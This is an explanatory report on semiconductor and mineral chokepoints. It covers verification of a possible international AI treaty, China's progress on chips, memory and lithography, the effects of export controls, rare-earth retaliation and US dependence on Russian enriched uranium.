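Suppliers can open their sales records, but they can do little else about chips they have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that covers 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and lists the company that owns the chip for 15.7 million of them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

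Inspectors would have to find the buildings holding these chips. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what a data centre looks like from outside.

| Size in H100s | Power use | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | None, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

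Satellites can detect most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, although this figure comes from a single study. If the owner tries to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 12,000 chips missing from the imaginary factory would be near the limit of detection if they were all in one building, and much harder to find if they were split among a dozen.

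Dividing chips among several sites used to make them less useful for training, but newer methods need less data to pass between the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. It suggests limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, which would slow joint training but still let the chips run finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models had up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by the standards of leading companies.

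### Cutting off a violator

Belfield's agreement would stop sales of advanced chips to a country that no longer met its standards. The draft agreement would add diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and would allow members to disrupt a dangerous project if those measures failed.

Chips keep working after sales stop, so some researchers propose designing them to need a licence that the supplier or an international body renews regularly. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired. Whoever issued the licences could then enforce conditions long after the sale. They could also shut down another country's data centres, which Ansari expects many governments to find unacceptable.

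The technology is not ready either. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those a treaty would need most, including reliable meters of how much computing a chip has done, were among the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. The concentration of chip manufacturing may not last much longer than that. Until the features exist, the draft agreement would rely on inspectors with physical access to the chips, which would be intrusive and expensive but require no new technology.

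### Military AI on ordinary chips

None of these measures would cover much of the AI in weapons. A drone that recognises targets can run a small model on a chip similar to those in phones or cars, which have many makers and billions of users. Sastry and colleagues describe specialised military AI as a danger that needs other kinds of rules. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of chip controls, partly to protect privacy.

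An agreement might still affect these weapons indirectly. Developers can train a large model and then use it to produce a smaller one that fits on a drone. Inspectors might detect the large model's training, but they would not detect a military that trained a small model from the start. The draft agreement would restrict sales of other advanced chips to non-members, but members could trade them freely, so it would not prevent an arms race in drones between members.

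### If a supplier or China stays outside

Taiwan makes most AI chips but would have trouble signing a treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft agreement cites Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. If Taiwan refused something similar for chips, inspectors could still count the chips that arrived in members' data centres, but they would not know how many had gone elsewhere.

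If the Dutch government stayed out of the agreement, members could still count chips at TSMC, but ASML could sell EUV machines to non-members. Those countries could eventually make chips that no inspector had seen. If one memory-producing country stayed out, the immediate damage would be smaller, as long as non-members still lacked the machines to make advanced processors.

China is harder to replace because it is both a leading developer of AI and a producer of its own chips. Belfield thinks an agreement among the United States and its allies is more likely than one that includes China. Without China in the agreement, refusing to supply it would work much like current export controls, with the same smuggling, and inspectors would have no access to Chinese factories. The draft agreement estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped developing AI, a Chinese company might catch up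 in about six months. Its plan therefore depends on China joining.

If China joined, foreign suppliers could still withhold machines and parts, but they could not cut off the chips China makes at home. The United States would also be difficult to punish. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle refuse to supply an American violator, but all three rely on the United States for their security. The draft agreement therefore gives the two powers a more direct check on each other. Any training run above a modest size would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be present at the data centre.

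## How fast can buyers find or build a substitute?

Foreign suppliers' leverage over China depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve. Any buyer that loses a critical input has three options: find another seller, make the input domestically, or adopt a method that needs less of it. Another seller with spare capacity may be able to deliver within weeks, while learning to make the input can take years or decades. Better methods appear continually, and a buyer can use them without building a factory.

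### Another seller

European buyers could switch quickly from American to Soviet enriched uranium because the Soviet plants already existed. When no suitable rival exists, a strict export rule can encourage a company to become one, as American rules on satellites did.

In the 1990s Chinese rockets launched American-made communications satellites. After some launches failed, American satellite companies helped investigate, and Congress concluded that the companies had given China information useful for missiles. From 1999 the United States treated commercial communications satellites as munitions. The rules also covered American components in foreign satellites, so a European manufacturer that used even a few needed American permission to launch from China.

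The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing a satellite without controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one in 2005, about six years after the rules changed. American manufacturers lost market share in those years, but the rules were not the only cause, because demand for satellites had also collapsed when the telecoms boom ended. Congress allowed looser controls from 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China.

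Avoiding American parts was harder than it looked. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled components without the proper licences. Some of these components had ended up in the satellites that were supposed to contain no American parts, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

The foreign direct product rule gives chip-equipment companies a similar reason to remove American technology from their products. They would find this much harder than Alcatel did, because advanced chip factories depend on so many American machines. Still, the more often the United States uses the rule, the more a company can gain from escaping it.

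### What companies tell their investors

*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies respond when governments restrict their trade. It uses language models to analyze more than 360,000 transcripts of calls between executives and investors worldwide, about 220,000 similar documents from Chinese companies, and about 200,000 analysts' reports. Three of the four economists also wrote the theory of coercion that measures a hegemon's power by what its target would lose.

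The economists first used a model to check whether each document discussed tariffs, sanctions, export controls or related policies. If it did, they used the model to answer about 55 further questions, such as whether the company was increasing its research because of the policy. An increase counted as 1, a cut as −1, and no change or a mix of increases and cuts as 0. They averaged the scores of all companies that reported being affected.

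Companies affected by tariffs mainly reported changing their prices. Those affected by export controls were more likely to report extra research and investment, and nearly all of this increase was in the countries the controls targeted. Much of it came from Chinese companies trying to replace American products. Rigol Technologies, which makes electronic measuring instruments, told investors in September 2023 that export controls had created bottlenecks and that its industry needed more research. Some Chinese technology companies also looked for other sellers and reported buying chips from Samsung in South Korea and suppliers in Vietnam and Malaysia.

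The study records what companies said, so it cannot show how much they spent or whether their research succeeded. Chinese executives also have political reasons to sound enthusiastic about self-reliance. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without export controls.

The comparison with tariffs is also weak because the two policies cover different goods. Clayton and colleagues found that American companies were more likely to face export controls if they made goods that China would find costly to lose. Tariffs cover a much wider range of goods, many of them easy to buy elsewhere. Companies may therefore do more research after export controls than after tariffs because the controlled goods are harder to replace, not because a ban affects them differently from a tax.

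The models also made mistakes. When Clayton and colleagues reworded the questions and compared two models, they found that, on average, about 70 per cent of the variation in the answers reflected real differences between documents and the rest was noise. That share is comparable to that in many economic surveys and high enough to detect a broad pattern.

### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips, planned to ship about 1.5 million of them in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to udn's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. About half would be from its new Ascend 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion.

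This is fast growth, but some forecasts had been far higher. *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (RealClearMarkets, 2025), an opinion article, cited an expectation that Huawei would make 5 million chips in 2026. Huawei cannot meet demand even at home. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that this older chip had sold out by August.

SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, produces Huawei's processors with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography instead of EUV. The best version, immersion DUV, puts a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. Its light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so SMIC has to build up the finest patterns in several steps. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, quote an analyst who warns that each extra step adds a chance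 of misalignment or defects.

SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does with comparable processes. JP Morgan estimates that turning a wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend processor takes about eight months, whereas TSMC needs about three for similar technology. Nvidia's best chip also has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, according to udn.

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 processors, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. China can build more power stations, but it is short of chips, and this approach uses more of them in each system.

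### The memory shortage

A Chinese company that can make the processor still needs high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Nearly two years later, no Chinese manufacturer could produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory but does not disclose who makes it.

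The memory maker CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of memory, by the end of 2026. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (The Standard) reports that only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT must make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. In tests, the working chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

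A company would not normally start production with such poor yields, but CXMT is doing so because its customers have few alternatives. They have been buying foreign memory through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the usual price. Huawei raised the price of its forthcoming Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). These price rises are good evidence that the memory controls have had an effect, although memory was also scarce worldwide.

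### A large share of a small market

Estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market differ partly because they count different things. The research firm TrendForce, which counts AI servers, expects Chinese chip suppliers to have 56 per cent of the market in 2026, up from 46 per cent in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Chips that Chinese internet companies design for their own use account for another 23 per cent, which leaves 21 per cent for foreign suppliers.

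Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, says only that the domestic share is above 50 per cent, and that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the company's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero. That figure covers Nvidia's own sales, so it excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia later shipped some H200s to the region, but they brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

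None of these shares measures how much computing power China has. Suppose a country uses 100 new AI chips a year, 40 of them made domestically. If foreign sellers deliver only 10 the next year and domestic output does not change, the domestic share doubles to 80 per cent, but the country gets half as many new chips.

Total computing power gives a very different picture from market shares. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and expects it to remain far behind in 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would then be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage would fall even as Huawei made five times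 as many chips, because Nvidia's total would grow faster.

The Council's percentages are lower than Bernstein's partly because they cover only Huawei and compare it with Nvidia's worldwide sales. China also has other chip makers and the Nvidia chips it bought earlier. The Council called its assumptions about Huawei very aggressive, and Huawei planned 1.5 million chips for 2026, a quarter fewer than the Council assumed.

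The gap could narrow if China's factories expand as planned. Chinese chip makers aim to increase output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that the real problem was how few China could make. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 and to ease considerably within about five years.

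### Home-made lithography machines

To expand that much, Chinese chip makers need more lithography machines, and until recently ASML supplied nearly all of their immersion DUV machines. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not produce such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. About a month later, news broke that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production (*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026), and ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent in a day.

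The forecast may still prove right. The company planned to deliver five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to 최's *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV*, a South Korean news report. JP Morgan's analysts cautioned that building a few machines is very different from making ones that work accurately and reliably through thousands of production runs. Even so, a chip maker that can buy its second-best machines at home is less exposed to a future ban on foreign ones.

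EUV is much further away. Chinese engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the team used parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. Chinese institutes have also struggled to match the precision of the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

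The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Analysts cited by udn expect China to need at least ten years to catch up with existing EUV technology, and the most pessimistic say fifty. These estimates differ partly because making a first working chip on a prototype is much easier than building a machine that a factory can run profitably all day.

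In 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, and it needs another three to five years to bring the technology to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Early machines in one of ASML's later series had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which was still too weak for high-volume production.

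China knows that EUV works, which ASML did not know when it started. But people who copy a machine do not gain its builders' experience, as Pakistan discovered with its stolen centrifuge plans. The available evidence suggests that China will probably build an EUV machine eventually, but it only weakly supports any particular date.

### Did the controls speed China up?

China wanted its own chip industry before the United States imposed controls. In 2015 the Chinese government announced "Made in China 2025", a ten-year plan to move into high-technology industries, including semiconductors. The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and restricted the wider Chinese chip industry in 2022. China would therefore have done some of its current chip research even without American controls.

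Critics think the controls made that effort far more urgent. American Affairs (2026) argues that the controls pushed companies, ministries and local governments to advance the whole industry "on a compressed timetable". A plausible reason is that the controls gave Chinese chip makers customers who had been buying from Nvidia, which still had 66 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2024. Eric Xu of Huawei now presents assured supply as the advantage of Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to them.

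Beijing also created some of this demand. Deputy premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly told large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor. Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Looser American controls might therefore not have restored Nvidia's position, at least by 2026.

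The Council on Foreign Relations defends the controls, arguing that SMIC cannot get past its present technology without better equipment. Neil Shah, of the research firm Counterpoint, told Kwang and Lee that the controls had slowed China's most advanced work in the short term, but that Beijing can keep funding its chip makers without worrying about profits.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, because controls can increase China's spending on chip-making equipment and still leave it with fewer AI chips than it could have bought on an open market. Chinese companies are paying more for weaker chips and still cannot get enough, which is strong evidence of a present shortage. The evidence that the controls sped up China's progress is weaker, since nobody can observe how Chinese toolmakers would have done without them. However, the EUV project is part of a six-year national programme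 that started at about the time the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales. The controls have probably reduced China's computing power in the 2020s and brought forward the date when it can do without foreign machines.

That trade could be worthwhile for a government that needs a few years to negotiate an agreement, but it is a poor one for a government that wants to rely on the same chokepoint for decades.

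### Doing more with fewer calculations

A developer short of chips can also look for ways to train or run a model with fewer calculations, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. DeepSeek's V4, for example, has up to a trillion parameters but uses only about 37 billion at a time, selecting the parts of the model that suit each piece of text. It therefore needs far fewer calculations than a model of the same size that uses every parameter.

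*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. AI models soon reach the top score on most tests, so the researchers combined many tests into a single scale to compare old and new models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year.

If a task takes 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency grows sixfold a year, after two years the same task takes:

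10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The table compares the two estimates over three years.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, a task that takes 576 H100s a month today would take only 16 H100s a month in two years, few enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty on superintelligence. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

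A buyer with few chips may not benefit this much. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, the kind of design that V4 uses makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Leading companies also keep some of their best methods secret, so others may have to rediscover them.

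Recent figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest that these methods are already very important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world at the time. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

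His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could miss some very capable ones, so Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, and companies need it to run a finished model for millions of users. A developer with few chips can therefore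 train a capable model and still be unable to discover new methods as quickly or run as many copies.

The extent to which more efficient use of chips weakens a chokepoint depends on what the suppliers want it to do. If American and Chinese developers both get six times as much from each chip, China still has 14 per cent of America's computing power, so controls meant to preserve a lead can keep working. But an agreement meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability becomes harder to enforce every year, because a violator needs fewer chips. Inspectors who might notice 10,000 missing chips would eventually have to notice a few hundred.

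## What happens when a sole supplier retaliates or is cut off?

A country that loses a critical input can sometimes get it back by withholding something the supplier needs, instead of finding a substitute. China wants advanced AI chips from the United States and its allies, which depend on China for rare earths and for gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips.

Mutual dependence of this kind is common because the stages of a supply chain have different requirements. Developing lithography machines takes decades of precision engineering, while refining rare earths takes a tolerance for pollution and low profits. China kept investing in refining while other countries closed their plants. A government can therefore dominate the most advanced part of an industry and still depend on a rival for a cheap material.

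Fishman's third test for a chokepoint is that the country using it suffers little, and a chokepoint can fail that test if the target retaliates. Suppose a government values blacklisting a smuggler at $1 billion and expects that retaliation, if it came, would cost $20 billion. Blacklisting makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 5 per cent. A rival with a strong chokepoint may therefore deter many small acts of enforcement without using that chokepoint.

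### Japan's experience after 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. China supplied around 90 per cent of Japan's rare earths at the time, and these shipments then largely stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within weeks, though it had other diplomatic reasons to do so.

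The Japanese government then paid for alternatives. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million to Lynas, an Australian mining company building a refinery in Malaysia. Japan also built up stocks and supported recycling, and its manufacturers redesigned some motors to use less of the scarcest elements. By the late 2010s China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen to about 60 per cent. In Clayton and colleagues' formula, that change cuts the cost factor of a full Chinese embargo from 10 to 2.5 for a hard-to-replace input.

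Despite this average, Japan still bought nearly all of its dysprosium and terbium from China. Magnets need small amounts of both to keep working at high temperatures. Japan's imports of raw dysprosium fell by 82 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a report linked in *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Fifteen years of diversification had protected Japan much better against a general embargo than against one limited to a few elements.

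Private investors fared worse. The American company Molycorp revived a rare-earth mine in California when prices rose sharply after 2010, but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. A dominant supplier that resumes sales can drive out of business new competitors, which may therefore need government support long after a crisis ends.

### China's controls and the truce

China's share of the rare earth supply chain rises at each stage from mine to magnet. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National. Its share of magnet production is 94 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). A new mine outside China therefore helps a carmaker little if the ore still has to go to China for refining.

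The supply of gallium is even more concentrated. China provided 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to US government figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Companies use gallium in power electronics and radio equipment, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American controls on chip technology.

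In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Deliveries of magnets slowed, and the United States responded by restricting exports of ethane, a raw material for plastic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that America supplied 98 per cent of China's ethane and that the two countries had reached "mutual-assured annoyance". *If you annoy Trump, he can annoy you back equally* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in London that June, China agreed to approve licences for magnets and the United States agreed to lift some of its restrictions, though not those on powerful AI chips.

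China went much further in October 2025. It added five more rare earths, processing equipment and some battery materials to its list. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad for the first time. Certain foreign products, such as magnets, would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A $10,000 shipment of magnets between two foreign countries could have needed Beijing's permission because it contained $10 worth of Chinese material. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares the rule to the American controls on foreign-made chips.

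Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. Both sides paused tariffs, and China promised to buy American soybeans again and suspended the October controls before the foreign-content rule took effect. On 9 November 2026, just before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

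| Chinese measure | Date introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

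The truce did not stop all retaliation. On 8 June 2026 the United States added names to its list of Chinese military companies, and two weeks later China imposed export controls on ten American firms, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies trying to build an American supply. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the measure as largely symbolic for China's magnet exports, but predicts that it will raise costs and cause delays for American rare-earth projects. A dominant supplier can slow future competitors this way if they need its equipment or materials to get started.

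Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would "catch" China in rare earths within ten months. That is very unlikely for refining and magnets, given China's current share of both and the nine years a typical mining project takes.

### What Beijing and Washington say the controls are for

The US and Chinese governments both say their controls protect national security. Washington wants to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. China's commerce ministry has called stricter enforcement of its mineral controls a normal way to safeguard national security, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026). Since July 2026, the ministry has offered rewards to people who report illegal exports, including shipments through third countries. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, says in Global Times' *China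 extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* that the controls help prevent greater international instability.

China's stated reasons fit some of its measures better than others. Rare-earth magnets go into missiles, so banning their sale to the US military serves the stated purpose. A ban on gallium for every American buyer, including makers of phone chargers, is harder to explain that way, especially when China suspends it at the same time as a tariff truce. In October 2026 a ministry spokesman said China was ready to help European companies get rare-earth licences and hoped Europe would help with licences for Chinese companies in return.

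American policy is open to the same criticism. If a chip is too dangerous to sell to China, a better trade deal does not make it safer. Each government can now cite the other's bargaining as evidence that the other's security concerns are insincere. This would make it harder for them to reach an agreement on chokepoints, because both would have to trust it.

China is also extending its controls to AI. In October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited or restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, including some used in large models, AI agents and chip design. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that exporters must already register sales of these technologies, although the final scope is unsettled.

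### Did the threat of retaliation weaken chip enforcement?

After the Busan meeting, the United States suspended its rule blacklisting companies at least half owned by listed ones, and China suspended the broad rare-earth controls it had announced less than two weeks after the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued that rule. This is the clearest sign that China's retaliation worked, because the United States gave up a tool against smugglers' subsidiaries, at least for a time, to get relief from Chinese controls.

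It is less clear whether the threat of Chinese retaliation led the administration to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in July 2025. Singh's *Tech curbs?* cites a Financial Times report that American officials feared Chinese retaliation and told BIS to hold back on tougher controls. Lutnick said at the time that the H20 was part of the deal over magnets. But Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had personally lobbied for the sales, and the administration might have allowed them without any Chinese threat.

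On 16 November 2026, reporters asked Trump about the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. He said that Lutnick "might have delayed" the decision because otherwise "you could have a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*.

The remark is good evidence that Trump considered China's reaction a legitimate reason to postpone enforcement, but weaker evidence of why Lutnick acted as he did. Trump was defending a colleague whose reportedly close relationship with Huang had come under scrutiny, and fear of a trade war was a more respectable explanation than favouritism. He also did not mention rare earths or say that China had threatened to retaliate over Megaspeed.

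Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* recounts an Axios investigation that supports part of his explanation. Axios's sources said that Lutnick had warned in a White House meeting that tighter restrictions could start a trade war. But they also said that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and early November 2026. If so, the president had already accepted the risk, and the delay came from the Commerce Department. The department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately comment on the rest of the account.

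Later events suggest that officials may have overestimated the danger. On the day of Trump's remarks, BIS issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and a week later it blacklisted Megaspeed. China warned of countermeasures over the rental rule, but the day after the blacklisting it extended its suspension of the gallium ban. The extension lasts only two months, though, so China may have been saving its response for the January negotiations.

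Fear of retaliation probably delayed some American enforcement between mid-2025 and November 2026. The decision to hold back more than 100 blacklistings to avoid angering Beijing supports this. The number of chips that reached China as a result is much harder to estimate, because Nvidia's lobbying, the enforcement agency's small size and disagreements among officials all had similar effects.

### Russian enriched uranium

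The United States once dominated the supply of enriched uranium but now buys about a quarter of its enrichment from Russia. Suppliers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort needed to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts world capacity in 2025 at 62.9 million SWU a year. The Russian state company Rosatom has 27.1 million of that, or 43 per cent. Urenco has 17.9 million, China's CNNC 10 million and France's Orano 7.5 million.

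Cheap Russian fuel helped to create this dependence. From 1993 to 2013 Russia diluted uranium from Soviet warheads and sold it to American power companies, and at its peak the programme supplied half of their fuel. The programme was a success for disarmament, but it made new Western plants a poor investment. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the energy of the older diffusion method but are expensive to build, so an owner needs many years of high prices to recover the money. Euromaidan Press' *Next five years* (2026) quotes an analyst who calls this a "structural trap" for Western companies.

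In May 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium until the end of 2040. The ban took effect that August, but the *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) lets the energy secretary waive it if a reactor has no other viable source or if the imports serve the national interest. The Act caps imports under these waivers at 476,536 kilograms in 2024, falling less than 4 per cent to 459,083 kilograms in 2027. All waivers end by 1 January 2028.

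Russia responded in November 2024 with its own ban on selling enriched uranium to the United States. The ban also allows exceptions, through one-off licences. A Kremlin spokesman said these would depend on Russia's interests, as World Nuclear News' *Russia places 'tit-for-tat' ban on US uranium exports* reports. Russia has since extended the ban to the end of 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *Russia*.

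Each country has therefore banned the trade but allowed it to continue. In 2025 Russia provided 26 per cent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought, more than the 23 per cent from plants in the United States, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). Russia's share had been 27 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. It rose in 2025 mostly because total purchases fell from about 15 million SWU to 13 million, while the amount from Russia rose only from roughly 3 million to 3.3 million. The average price of enrichment rose by 11 per cent that year, to $108.70 per SWU.

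Russia could have done more damage by cutting off sales before Western companies had built replacements. *Russia continues to export uranium to the United States* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, suggests that Russia held back to protect Rosatom's reputation. Rosatom sells reactors abroad that need fuel for decades, and potential customers would notice if it stopped supplying an existing customer. It also earns money from the trade, which President Putin put at more than $1 billion in 2025.

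Chinese trade may also have reduced the effect of the American ban. China sold no enriched uranium to the United States from 2020 to 2022, then sold large amounts in 2023 and 2024, while its own imports from Russia reached a record. China could be using Russian uranium at home and exporting what it enriches itself. The American law forbids swaps designed to get around the ban, but customs figures alone cannot show whether a company made a sale for that purpose.

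### Will new enrichment plants arrive in time?

Urenco's plant in New Mexico, the only commercial uranium enrichment plant in the United States, meets about a third of the country's demand. The table lists the main American projects, with figures from Power Magazine's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* and World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026).

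| Project | New capacity, million SWU a year | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco, expansion in New Mexico | 0.7 | Six of eight sets of centrifuges running by October 2026, the last due in spring 2027 |
| Centrus, Ohio | Not stated | First new capacity in 2029 |
| Urenco, new plant in New Mexico | 2.1 | First production in 2032, complete in 2036 |
| Orano, Tennessee | 7.4 | Decision on its licence due by 30 April 2027 |

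Only Urenco's first expansion will be ready when the waivers end in 2028, and it would replace about a fifth of what Russia supplied in 2025. Orano's plant could replace all of the Russian supply, but Orano does not yet have permission to build it. Centrus Energy announced in *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) that it had shipped its first new centrifuge ahead of schedule, but commercial production is still a long way off.

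American reactors may not run short in 2028. Urenco and Orano are also expanding in Europe. At a conference in March 2026, one industry participant said power companies had used long-term contracts to cover their needs until about 2030, while another warned of a shortage in the early 2030s, once stocks run down. The European Union, which has no ban, is also moving away from Russian supply. Its own plants provided 72.9 per cent of the enrichment delivered to its power companies in 2025, up from 64 per cent a year earlier, according to S&P Global.

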